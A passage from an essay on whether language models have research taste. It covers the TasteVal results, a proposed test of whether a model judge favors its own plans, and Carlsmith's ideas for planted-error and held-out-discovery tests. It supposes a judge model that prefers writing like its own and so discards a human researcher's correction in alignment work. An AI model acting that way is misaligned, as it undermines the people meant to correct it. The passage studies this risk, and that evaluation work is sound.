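*LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* draws a related distinction between strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to work on it. *TasteVal* tests only tactical taste. But the distinction doesn't explain all of the models' difficulties, because they also had trouble picking out the key findings, which happens after the work is done.

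The two studies also differ in their tasks, models and standards, and Epoch's graders may partly reward familiarity with how Epoch works. A more direct test would be to give a model its own plan and an expert's plan for the same *TasteVal* problem, unlabeled, and ask it which will score higher. Researchers could then run both plans and compare the scores with the model's predictions to see whether it favors its own.

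If a model acting as judge preferred its own work, the bias would be especially harmful in alignment research, where people are supposed to correct the models. In the invented project, a researcher might write the critique about hidden planning, and a model might write the one about the facets of intention. If the judge favors writing like its own, it will discard the researcher's correction.

Researchers can create feedback for some of the steps that lack it. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, then testing whether AI helps people find the ones they miss on their own. He also suggests keeping recent discoveries out of a model's training data and seeing whether non-specialists can use the model to reach the same results. He hopes that models will do much of this work, since it consists of experiments that people can check.

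Such tests give models and people practice on mistakes somebody already knows about. Nobody had noticed the assumption in the invented project, and a judge that finds every planted error could still miss it.
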